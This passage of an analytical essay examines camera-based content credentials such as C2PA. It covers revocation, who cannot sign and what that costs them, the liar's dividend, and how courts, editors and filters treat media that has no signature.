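Google appears to have removed a "Captured with a camera" note from a YouTube video that Buchanan posted, but neither Google nor C2PA seems to have published a formal reply. Removing the note doesn't change how other software treats the same kind of credential. A week later Google added credentials to its Messages app, where users can open a panel called "How this was made". Sood (2026) notes in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the panel shows a file's recorded history but not whether the file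 is real.

A security level is still useful because it shows which products would take more effort to subvert. A newsroom could demand the highest level for pictures that might start a riot and accept lower levels for pictures of a flower show. But the rating describes a product's protections when assessors examined it, and can't cover weaknesses that people discover later. A newsroom that accepted only the highest level would also reject honest pictures from cameras without that rating.

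Google's privacy design limits what revocation can do about Pixel forgeries. No two Pixel pictures share a public key, and Google (2025) says that nobody, including Google, can use the certificates to link one picture to another. If Google revokes the certificate on a forged picture, genuine pictures are unaffected, but so are other forgeries from the same phone. Revoking everything the app had signed would cover those forgeries but also discredit the pictures of every honest Pixel owner.

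Apple's system falls between these extremes because Apple can revoke one sensor's images without affecting anyone else's. A mistaken revocation would invalidate every reference image from one owner's phone. The buyer of a second-hand phone could also be harmed if an earlier owner had used it for forgeries and Apple revoked all the sensor's images regardless of date.

### Checking the scene as well as the signature

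As cameras become better protected, forgers have more reason to photograph a false image instead. Before Apple released its system, Buchanan expected the company's close control of hardware and software to be a significant advantage, and thought it might push forgers towards taking pictures of screens. This method doesn't require a flaw in the camera, because the sensor records real light from the forged scene and signs it correctly.

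Depth checks are one defence against photographs of screens. A phone with two lenses or a distance sensor can measure whether parts of a scene lie at different distances, so a photograph of a flat screen showing a crowded street should fail. But posters, paintings and printed documents are also flat, so a reporter's photograph of a leaked memo would fail too. Distant scenes are also hard to measure, because two lenses a centimetre apart get almost the same view of a far-off column of smoke. If software showed "flat scene" as a failed check, it would make honest pictures suspect. It would do less damage to record the measurement and let an editor compare it with what the picture is supposed to show.

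Apple's fraud analysis may have an advantage because raw sensor data can preserve traces that an ordinary photo loses, such as the fine pattern of a screen's pixels. Apple has not said whether it looks for them. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for forgers to practise against them, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring how many forgeries the tests miss or how many genuine pictures they reject.

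None of these checks would expose a staged scene. Actors in a real street have real depth, and the sensor data would be ordinary. An editor would have to find the deception another way, for example by comparing the picture with a bystander's photo from across the road, which may well be unsigned.

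## Who cannot sign and what it costs them

A bystander whose picture exposes a staged scene may have had no way to sign it. *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) is an early study of people in that position by WITNESS, which trains people to film abuses. WITNESS interviewed 21 people who build, use or study apps that sign pictures at the moment of capture. It found that the apps worked best on a newer phone with an unmodified operating system, GPS and an internet connection. Important footage of abuses often comes from places where people lack at least one of these.

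WITNESS does not oppose signing. It worked on ProofMode, an open-source signing app, and later joined C2PA, the coalition behind the signing standard. In its harms modelling, a study of how the standard could hurt people, C2PA assumes that many groups still will not or cannot sign even after worldwide adoption.

### Old and modified phones

A phone that signs content must store its private key securely, and its maker must keep fixing flaws that would expose the key to attackers. Truepic, one of the companies WITNESS interviewed, could not be sure that older phones met its security standard, and it showed a yellow warning flag when it detected a problem with the phone. Its competitor Serelay supported six-year-old phones, so the cut-off was partly the developer's choice. Developers have less choice when the protection is stronger. Apple, for example, puts the key into the camera sensor at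 the factory, so no update can bring its system to phones already in use.

*Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) describes a way to authenticate photographs without recording who took them. It acknowledges a related imbalance in legal and regulatory settings, where only pictures taken with participating manufacturers' hardware would carry a positive check.

Some owners remove the restrictions a manufacturer builds into a phone, which is called "jailbreaking" on an iPhone and "rooting" on an Android phone. They may do it to get around censorship, for example to install apps blocked in China or Myanmar. A modified phone can also run software that feeds a false location to a signing app, so the app can't verify what the phone reports.

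The 2016 game Pokémon GO shows what can happen when a company treats every modified phone as suspect. Players walk around to catch creatures, and cheats used modified phones to fake their location, so the game stopped working on such phones. According to WITNESS (2020), this shut out millions of people in the Global South, including people in Myanmar who used modified phones out of necessity. Most of the people shut out were not cheating.

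The signing apps of 2019 treated modified phones more carefully. Truepic, Serelay and ProofMode all worked on them and recorded the modification, so that an editor could weigh it against what else was known about the source. An ordinary viewer might misread that record, since people in the experiment by Feng and colleagues took technical notes about a picture's record as criticism of the picture. Content Credentials may not work on modified phones at all. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) says that the standard will not work with tools that give users access to the underlying system.

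### Slow or missing connections

A phone can sign a picture without an internet connection. ProofMode could do so in 2019, and it could also send a picture's identifying data by text message, which helps to show that the picture existed at a certain time. But a phone that stays offline too long can't get the time-stamp that keeps its signatures valid after the certificate expires. Someone who pays for every megabyte is also likely to send a small, compressed copy through a social network or messaging app, which loses the signature.

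In one documented case, a requirement to authenticate on the web hurt people with a poor connection. Meyer (2018), in *Securing Web Sites Made Them Less Accessible*, describes teaching web development in rural Uganda in July 2018. When Wikipedia loaded at all, it began to appear after 15 to 20 seconds on a good try and nearly a minute on a bad one. Kadlec (2018), in *On HTTPS and Hard Questions*, explains why. The school relied on a satellite link that had a delay of at least 506 milliseconds and typically lost between half and four-fifths of data packets, and its account had a monthly data limit.

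To reduce traffic over its satellite link, the school ran a caching server, a computer that saves a copy of each page the first time someone opens it and gives that copy to everyone who asks later. This doesn't work with HTTPS, which is designed to stop any computer between the reader and the website from reading the page. If 30 pupils open the same HTTPS page, the link has to carry it 30 times. The school could install its own certificate on every computer so that the server could decrypt the traffic, but the server could then read the pupils' passwords too.

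Meyer's account concerns one school, and its link would have been slow even without HTTPS. It does show that HTTPS can harm people who had no part in the decision to adopt it. HTTPS gave the site owners protection against tampering but deprived the pupils of their cache. If an owner had kept HTTP for the pupils' sake, Chrome would have marked the site "not secure", as it began to do for every HTTP page in the same month.

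### No authority willing to certify the signer

A website owner may have the equipment and skill to sign but find that no recognised authority will issue a certificate. This happened to Russian organisations after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Böck (2022), in *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions*, reported that several authorities, including DigiCert and Sectigo, had revoked Russian entities' certificates or were refusing to issue them. DigiCert's *Latest News In PKI* (2022) confirms that the company had not renewed existing certificates for addresses ending in .ru. Sanctions also prevented Western authorities from accepting Russian payments, according to TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*.

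The Russian state responded by setting up its own certificate authority, which two browsers recognised at the time. In June 2026, the Japanese certificate authority GlobalSign revoked the certificates of thousands of Russian domains to comply with American and European sanctions. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* reports that seven major Russian banks now use certificates from the state authority, which no mainstream browser trusts.

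A customer who opens the real site of one of these banks in an ordinary browser sees a warning. A criminal's copy of the site, with a certificate the criminal made, would trigger one too, so the warning no longer helps customers tell the two apart. Customers can remove it by installing the state's certificate by hand, but their browsers will then accept any site the state authority vouches for, including a false copy of a foreign mail service. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, which has an interest in saying so, says the loss of certificates has made Russian banking and email easier targets.

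Content Credentials use the same type of certificate, so sanctions law could affect them in the same way. An authority might have to refuse the maker of a Russian or Iranian camera app, even if dissidents use the app. Small developers can also be left out for reasons that aren't political. C2PA (2024) lists, as a possible harm, that niche tools serving particular communities may face obstacles in getting onto the trust list. An earlier version, C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment*, instead gave the example of creators who lack a compliant certificate.

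### Cost and skill

In 2019 most of the signing apps that WITNESS examined were free or had a free version, but most worked only in English. C2PA thinks signing tools will probably leave out languages with small markets. It cites Myanmar, where many people kept using Zawgyi, a typeface that encodes Burmese differently from the international standard. This caused trouble for companies that made mobile apps.

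Large buyers can get signing tools that individuals cannot. Amber Authenticate, a system that fingerprints video as a camera records it, worked mainly with American police forces, which could build it into officers' body cameras. WITNESS points out that a protester at the same event would have had no access to it. If the two recordings conflicted, only the officer's would come with proof that nobody had altered it, even if the protester's showed more of what happened.

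A large news organisation can hire forensic specialists and build signing into its publishing system, while a community paper may depend on an outside company. WITNESS suggests that large newsrooms release their tools as open-source software, citing SecureDrop as a model. Whistleblowers use SecureDrop to send documents to the New York Times, and much smaller organisations can run it too.

A small email operator can do everything in its power and still lose mail because of someone else's decision. After Yahoo changed its policy, large services refused posts to John Levine's church list, even though the list authenticated its mail.

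### Danger from being identified

Some people could easily sign their content but have good reason not to. WITNESS has worked with bystanders who filmed police violence in Rio de Janeiro, and reports that some were driven from their homes after being identified. Tella, an app for documenting abuses, can record where and when a picture was taken. Human rights advocates using it in Yemen were so afraid this data would expose them that they turned the feature off completely.

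Hidden marks have helped identify a source before. Many colour printers add tiny yellow dots to every page, in a pattern that identifies the printer. WITNESS cites these dots as one of the clues that led to the 2017 arrest of Reality Winner, who had leaked a document about Russian interference in the American election.

Signing some pictures can also help identify who took the unsigned ones. Every camera sensor has irregularities that leave a faint pattern in its images, and with enough pictures an analyst can recognise the camera. If an activist signs a picture of a public march, with its time and place, and a week later films a beating on the same phone without signing, an investigator who matches the sensor pattern can link the video to the march. The activist would be safer never signing, or using a separate phone for unsigned footage.

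The app eyeWitness to Atrocities lets an organisation vouch for footage without exposing its source. It collects no names, and most of the people who use it work under an alias for local groups. If a court asks, the organisation behind the app can show that the footage has not changed since capture. But it usually gets to know each group first, which sometimes takes as much as a year, so the arrangement does not help someone who happens to witness a shooting.

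### C2PA's assessment and its reply

C2PA's harms assessment, published in June 2024, lists 34 possible harms and rates each on severity, number of people affected, likelihood, frequency, and extra impact on vulnerable groups. Seven harms have the top rating on all five scales. One is an "implied falsehood" around media without credentials, which would discredit people who cannot or prefer not to use the standard. Another is a two-tier system of public trust that would favour media companies able to afford signing over small publishers and citizen journalists.

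The ratings are the judgements of a task force that drew on WITNESS's consultations, and they describe the early period, when only a few companies sign. The top rating for likelihood looks too high for ordinary viewers at this stage, because they seldom notice a missing mark. It makes more sense for editors, automated ranking systems and officials, who may apply a rule that viewers would not think of.

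The coalition's main reply is that signing is optional and need not name anyone. Its guiding principles, quoted in WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, bar the specifications from requiring those who make statements about a file to identify themselves. The technical standard allows signers to use a pseudonym or remain anonymous. A companion document on remedies, C2PA (2024), also addresses several of the other obstacles.

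| Obstacle | C2PA's answer | What the answer leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Old phone | The standard does not rule out old devices, and C2PA planned guidance for simple versions | Someone has to write and maintain the software |
| No connection | Software can sign entirely offline | The signature lapses with the certificate unless the phone gets a time-stamp first |
| Tool missing from the trust list | Viewers can keep a private address book of signers they trust | Other people's software still reports an unverified signer |
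| Unlicensed software | None, since C2PA does not expect signing to work with pirated programs | The user has to pay or find a free program |
| Danger from being identified | The signer can stay anonymous | Time, place and choice of tool can still point to a person |

C2PA gives a single response to the harm it calls implied falsehood and to four other kinds of misinformation. Much of that response concerns protecting keys and managing the trust list, which does nothing for someone who has no signature. The advice on display is more relevant, because there C2PA tells designers to avoid disenfranchising people who do not use the standard.

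Anonymous signing can work well when a photographer belongs to a large group. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes someone who documents human rights abuses and wants to hide from a hostile government but disclose an affiliation with an agency such as Reuters or AFP. Viewers would learn that the agency stands behind the picture but not who took it. The protection is weaker in a smaller group, because if the agency has only one photographer in the country, naming the agency identifies the photographer. Freelancers can't use this approach because they have no agency to name.

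### When someone else requires the signature

Only whoever controls the setting can choose whether to sign. In an earlier version of its standard, C2PA said that creators and publishers "always have control over whether provenance data is included". Since version 2.2, it has only "strongly encouraged" software makers to give them that control. The World Privacy Forum also warns that products could override C2PA's privacy guidance.

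An employer can require staff to sign their work without breaking any rule. C2PA's assessment anticipates such requirements, which a staff photographer could hardly refuse. It also anticipates less direct pressure from platforms that rank signed posts higher, so that people have to sign if they want their work seen. C2PA did not expect large social networks to demand credentials. The assessment recommends that C2PA warn them against doing so while many people lack the tools, but C2PA has no power to stop them.

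WITNESS examined these pressures in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which it launched in Geneva in July 2026. The study works through seven scenarios in which someone uses credentials against the people who made or checked a file, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*. The scenarios are fictional, so they show what the technology permits but not how often such misuse happens.

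Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells a story about a documentary filmmaker whose foreign distributors require software that supports the standard. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. The standard does not require her name, but by default the program attaches these details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Late in production she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad, intending to stay anonymous, but the file includes her name.

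A human rights organisation might leave its name off footage from a war zone, but the credential would still name the software it used. If the organisation has openly signed work from safer countries with the same software, a hostile government can search public records for other files from that program and find the organisation's name. The government would have few other suspects if only a few dozen people in the region used the program.

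This risk falls as more people sign. If millions of people use the same camera app, its name in a record reveals almost nothing about who used it. Wide adoption therefore makes signing safer for someone in danger, but it also makes not signing more suspicious.

Governments could go further than distributors. WITNESS notes that a state could require journalists to register their identity before their work could carry recognised credentials, and that this would need no change to the C2PA standard. Tanzania is a partial precedent, because its rules license people but do not involve signatures. Since 2018, those rules have required bloggers and social media journalists with more than a certain number of followers to register and pay about two million shillings in fees, and many who could not afford it stopped publishing online. Laws in the European Union and California do not oblige someone who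 takes a genuine photograph to sign it. A government mandate to sign is still a forecast, but Tanzania's rules make it more plausible.

### The liar's dividend

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that guilty people get from the existence of convincing fakes. Suppose a video shows a minister taking a bribe. The minister once had to explain the video but can now say that AI made it, and some viewers who would have believed it will hesitate. The excuse is easy to make, and it works better as the public learns more about fakes.

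If the video had no signature, the minister could also say that a real camera would have signed it, which sounds like evidence. While signing is rare, anyone can answer that hardly any genuine pictures are signed. That answer would fail once nearly all genuine videos were signed, even for a witness whose phone could not sign and to whom the general signing rate did not apply.

People have already dismissed genuine pictures as AI-made. In August 2024 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, wrote that a photograph of a crowd greeting his opponent, Kamala Harris, at Detroit's airport was an AI fake. His supposed proof was that the crowd did not appear in the reflection on the aircraft, and credentials played no part in the accusation. News photographers and live video had recorded thousands of people there.

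In the legal dispute between Johnny Depp and the actor Amber Heard, Depp's lawyer came closer to arguing from a missing record, saying that images of damage to the couple's property contained "no metadata" to confirm when they were taken. That was in 2019 or earlier, before Content Credentials existed, and the complaint was about missing dates rather than a missing signature. But like someone who distrusts an unsigned image, the lawyer treated the absence of a technical record as a reason for doubt, without considering how often genuine pictures lack one.

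Critics accused Muhammad Najem, a Syrian teenager who posted videos of the war to about 25,000 Twitter followers, of lying about where he was. He began to record with Truepic, which confirmed the time and place of his videos. At 15 he used it to make a 56-second appeal to President Trump to send observers to protect civilians in Idlib province, and he linked to the page that verified the video. Al Jazeera and other news organisations broadcast it.

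Najem's critics had not cited a missing signature, but a signature helped him answer them. He could provide one because he had a phone that ran the app and a good enough connection to upload the result, and because he was willing to make his location public. A witness who lacked any one of these would have faced the same accusations with an unsigned video. As more people sign their videos, accusers will find it easier to ask such a witness why there is no signature.

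## Rules for acting on a missing signature

When someone challenges a witness's video because it has no signature, a judge, an editor or software has to determine how much that matters. Judges in the United States and Canada have generally expected the challenger to offer some evidence against the particular recording. Proposed rules differ on whether a missing signature can be part of that evidence.

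### When absence stops being neutral

According to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, the paper on the International Criminal Court, a missing credential is ordinarily neutral, but it can matter if the item should reasonably have had one or if there is evidence that someone removed it. A missing credential can therefore matter in more cases as signing spreads. In 2017 the Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli that relied partly on social-media videos of alleged executions in Libya. The videos' lack of credentials means nothing, because the standard did not exist in 2017.

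The paper proposes a procedure in three stages. The party offering a video first explains where it came from and how it was collected and stored, and hands over any existing credential or AI label, but doesn't have to create a credential afterwards. The party objecting must then give a concrete reason to doubt this particular video, such as several inconsistent versions or a credential that contradicts the account of its origin. A missing credential is not enough by itself, and neither is the general point that AI can fake videos. If the reason is concrete, the judges examine the video more closely and can ask for the original file, hear an expert, give the video less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

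The main objection is that this procedure makes an accused person justify a doubt, although the Court's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. The paper argues that the accused has to give a reason for the doubt but doesn't have to prove that the video is fake, and that prosecutors must meet the same requirement when they challenge defence evidence. This argument works only if the defence can find a reason, which can be difficult because the prosecution often holds the original file. The paper therefore recommends that judges consider ordering disclosure before they dismiss an objection as too vague. The procedure is untested because the Court has not yet ruled on a fully argued claim that a video is AI-made.

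Under this proposal, a broken signature raises more suspicion than a missing one, because an invalid record can be a concrete reason for doubt. Mail services, however, are advised to treat the two alike. A photographer whose editing program broke the signature could face questions that someone whose copy had its signature removed would avoid. The harm is smaller than in email, because the judges would only look more closely, while a mail service might refuse the message.

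In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts also advised that missing provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy. They gave privacy, trade secrets and technical limits as legitimate reasons to omit it. But they expected that wide adoption might lead the public to suspect media that lacked credentials "without a reasonable justification for their absence". That would put the burden on the photographer, whereas the proposal for the Court leaves it with the objector.

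### Courts in the United States and Canada

*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case in which a woman received a recording of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police could not find the device that made it or trace the file. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence argued that nobody who had seen the events or made the recording could vouch for it, and that AI can now produce convincing fakes. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that her testimony was enough for the jury to see the video, and that the defence had no evidence that anyone had manipulated it.

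A rule requiring a signature or a documented file history would have excluded this video. The court relied on the woman's knowledge of the scene, so it did not need to consider how many genuine videos are signed.

Some legal scholars doubt that people can do this job. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper on the federal evidence rules, which leave authenticity to judges, juries and lawyers. According to the abstract, the rules tacitly assume that these people can distinguish genuine from synthetic media well enough. The Iowa witness had an easier task than judging whether a video looked artificial, because she compared it with a room and a tattoo she knew. Her testimony would be weaker against a forger who had photographs of both.

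US federal courts currently admit a recording if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party offering it claims. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a draft rule with a stricter test for suspected AI fakes. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the item. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not. The word of a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough for this second step, because a good fake can fool the witness too. In the Iowa case the defence would have failed at the first step, so the result would probably have been the same.

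Under the draft's second step, a judge admits an item only if it is probably genuine. A judge who follows this rule treats excluding a real recording as about as harmful as admitting a fake one.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence at the first step. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge. They include missing metadata, unexplained compression artefacts and the lack of an original file when a party offers a copy. Suppose a bystander sends a video through a messaging app and later loses the phone. The copy has no metadata and shows compression, and there is no original file. A judge who counted these as three separate reasons for doubt would overstate the case against the video, because all three have the same innocent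 explanation.

Capra's list makes sense for recordings that normally reach court with their metadata and originals, such as police body-camera footage. Most honest copies of video from messaging apps would show the faults on the list, so those faults are weak evidence of fakery, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The list covers ordinary metadata, such as the time of recording, as well as signatures. A missing signature alone would be even weaker evidence today.

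The committee decided in May 2026 not to propose the rule for now, partly because few courts had faced the problem. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a recording as a deepfake. Brinsa points out that such a survey misses fakes that nobody questioned. In one Texas case, prosecutors obtained an indictment using audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated, though nobody has established that AI made it. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. By November officials were "inching toward mothballing" their AI evidence rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

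Judges can already stop a lawyer from casting doubt on everything. Furman's report cites a 2019 appeal in which a defendant wanted to show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message. The appeal court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the demonstration because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. Someone who showed a jury how many cameras now sign their pictures, without connecting this to the camera in question, would be making a similar argument.

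Under Canada's guidelines for judges, a claim that a video is AI-made likewise needs specific support, such as unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history, a missing original or a motive to fabricate. Lee (2026) summarises the guidelines in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. They do not bind the courts but explain how existing law applies. They also treat admissibility and weight as separate questions, so a judge can admit a bystander's video but give it little weight until other evidence supports it. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario is also drafting rules on such evidence for civil cases.

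### A filter that hides unsigned pictures

Fotoware sells software that organisations use to store and search their images. It lets users exclude "unverified or AI modified images" from search results. The company says it "can't tell you an unsigned image is genuine or fake."

The effect of the filter depends on how many of the genuine pictures in the library are signed. Suppose a library holds 10,000 pictures from outside sources, including 100 forgeries, all unsigned. If 0.2% of the genuine pictures are signed, a filter that removes every unsigned file hides all 100 forgeries and about 9,880 genuine pictures, leaving about 20. If 95% are signed, it hides the forgeries and 495 genuine pictures. An organisation could get much closer to 100% in a library that holds only its own staff's recent work, provided that every camera signs and every program keeps the record. The filter would still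 hide its older archive.

The filter also gives no notice when it hides a picture. An editor who searches for pictures of a flood with the filter on will not see the bystander's picture or any sign that it exists, and the bystander will not learn that a setting hid it. The filter does less harm if each user turns it on for a particular search than if an administrator turns it on for everyone.

Fotoware's product illustration puts a cross beside the words "No credentials found" and adds that AI involvement "cannot be ruled out". The same is true of nearly every picture on today's news sites. The experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that an editor may well read the cross as a judgment on the picture itself.

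### A publisher that promises to sign everything

A mail service can act on a domain owner's DMARC policy, and a browser can act on a site's HSTS instruction, even if few other domains or sites have made the same promise. A news publisher could similarly promise that all its images are signed.

A promise to sign pictures could not be stored only in the pictures themselves. C2PA bases trust on the identity of whoever signed a file's record, so if a file has no record, the software has no signer to check. It would have to look for the promise elsewhere, starting from the name or web address under which the picture appears.

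IPTC's list of verified news publishers lets software confirm that a signed item came from one of them, but it doesn't show how much of a publisher's work is signed. According to IPTC's *Media Provenance*, a publisher applies and proves its identity, a well-known certificate authority issues the certificate, and IPTC adds it to the list, which checking software can read. IPTC reports that the members include Deutsche Welle, the news agency AFP and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

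No news publisher had signed any of the images in IPTC's crawl, which suggests that few publishers sign routinely. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a listed publisher's unsigned pictures as suspect unless that publisher had also promised to sign them.

A publisher that promises to sign its images would need to limit the promise to one it can keep. The promise could cover every image file on the publisher's own website from a certain date, and exclude the archive and copies on other sites. The publisher would first need to check what readers receive, much as domain owners read DMARC reports before they publish a strict policy. A delivery network that recompresses images could break the signatures and make the publisher's own pictures look forged.

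Suppose CBC made such a promise and 99.9% of the files it delivered directly arrived with valid signatures. Someone then presents an unsigned picture of a riot as CBC's. The table is based on the assumptions that no forgery carries CBC's signature or matches a record CBC has stored, that a social network strips 95% of signatures, and that a search finds the stored record for 90% of the pictures that have one.

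| What the viewer has | Genuine CBC pictures that would look the same | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| An unsigned file said to come straight from CBC | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| An unsigned copy from the social network | 95% | 1.05 |
| The same copy, after a search finds no matching record | 10% | 10 |

If one in ten such pictures in CBC's name is forged, the missing signature on the social-network copy leaves the chance of forgery at about one in ten. A failed search raises it to slightly more than one in two, which would justify a call to CBC but not yet a public accusation. The search raises the estimate because it tests something that remains after a signature is stripped. The four security agencies recommend this kind of backup.

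A successful search doesn't settle the matter either. A forger may have altered a genuine CBC photograph so slightly that it still matches the stored record. The viewer has to compare the two pictures and then check whether the caption fits the original.

CBC could keep its promise and still publish the bystander's photograph by checking it and adding its own signature, as Reinitz suggested for anonymous sources. If the phone had signed the picture, CBC might want to remove the phone's record to protect the bystander. In older guidance, C2PA generally advises against replacing a file's record, but accepts that a publisher may want to remove the capture and editing details and leave only its own. Viewers would then depend entirely on CBC's checks.

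A promise to sign one's own media can also give powerful people a new excuse to dismiss genuine recordings. The security agencies argue that if someone consistently signs their own media, others will find it harder to pass off a fake image of that person as legitimate. This is true of images that supposedly came from the person's own office, but not of images taken by someone else. A minister whose staff sign every official video could dismiss a bystander's recording of a bribe as unsigned, although the promise never covered other people's recordings.

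Small publishers may be unable to make a recognised promise. IPTC says its current conditions for joining the list may be restrictive because it is limiting the number of eligible organisations in the early stages. The rule would not make small publishers' unsigned pictures more suspect, but readers may come to prefer publishers that have made a promise. A forger can also avoid the rule by using the name of a publisher that has made no promise.

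### How the rules compare

| Rule | Signing rate it assumes | False alarms | Forgeries it misses | Burden on people who cannot sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing signature is neutral unless one should exist | None, since it adjusts to the source | Few, if judges know which devices sign | Unsigned forgeries from sources that rarely sign | Low, though they may have to explain the absence |
| Missing metadata or original can support a challenge | Genuine recordings usually arrive with both | Many for footage from messaging apps | Forgeries with invented metadata and a plausible original | They must find other proof, sometimes at a cost |
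| Software hides every unsigned picture | Nearly 100% in the library | Nearly all genuine outside pictures at today's rate | Signed forgeries | Editors never see their pictures |
| Unsigned files in a declared signer's name are suspect | Nearly 100% for that signer only | Few for direct files, many if applied to stripped copies | Forgeries in any other name | None, unless the signer makes its sources sign |

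The filter stops every unsigned forgery, but only because it stops nearly everything. The declared-signer rule balances errors much better within its narrow scope. The neutral rule best fits current signing rates for the bystander's picture, which comes from no declared signer. But it leaves an unsigned forgery as credible as it was, so its users must look for other evidence.

### Evidence that can replace a signature

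For digital evidence, the paper on the International Criminal Court lists the original source, the history of collection, the place and time shown, weather data, satellite images and witnesses. Editors who verify eyewitness pictures use many of the same checks. They can compare a street in the picture with a map, the shadows with the claimed time, and the scene with other people's footage.

An editor has less time than a judge and doesn't have to give reasons. In court, anyone who objects to a bystander's video must explain why, and the other side can answer. Nobody speaks for the bystander in a newsroom, so an editor who feels uneasy about an unsigned picture can drop it. A rule requiring a call to the source before anyone rejects a picture for lack of a signature would give the bystander some of the protection a court provides.

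Other evidence can outweigh a missing signature even when signing is common. Suppose 1% of all pictures are forged, and 95% of genuine pictures are signed but no forgeries are. An unsigned picture then has about a 17% chance of being a forgery. Suppose also that an editor can find footage of the same event from an unrelated person for 30% of genuine street scenes but only 0.5% of forged ones. Finding such footage is 60 times as likely when the picture is genuine, so it lowers the chance of forgery to about 0.3%. Finding none raises the chance only to about 22%, because 70% of genuine scenes have no such footage either.

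The second recording has to be independent. A forger who can generate one view of a riot can generate another and post it from a different account. An editor should therefore trust a source with a long history, or someone the editor can call, more than a second anonymous upload.

The Canadian guidelines warn judges about careful phrases such as "I received this video from another person", because the speaker may know nothing about how the video was made. A bystander who filmed the event can describe what happened before and after the recording and answer questions about it, while a friend who forwarded the file can confirm only when they received it.

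Storage records have a similar limit. A hash and a list of everyone who handled a file can show that it has not changed since an investigator collected it, but not that the video was real when it was collected. The original file from the phone is more useful because an expert can examine data that later copies lose. But it may no longer exist if soldiers seized the phone or its owner deleted the video before reaching a checkpoint.

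Some of these checks require more from the source than others. Matching a street to a map or searching for other footage requires nothing from the person who filmed the scene. Handing over the original file may reveal the phone and its location, and testifying usually reveals a name. An editor or investigator can start with the checks that require the least from the source, and ask for the phone or the name only if doubt remains and the picture is important enough to justify the risk.
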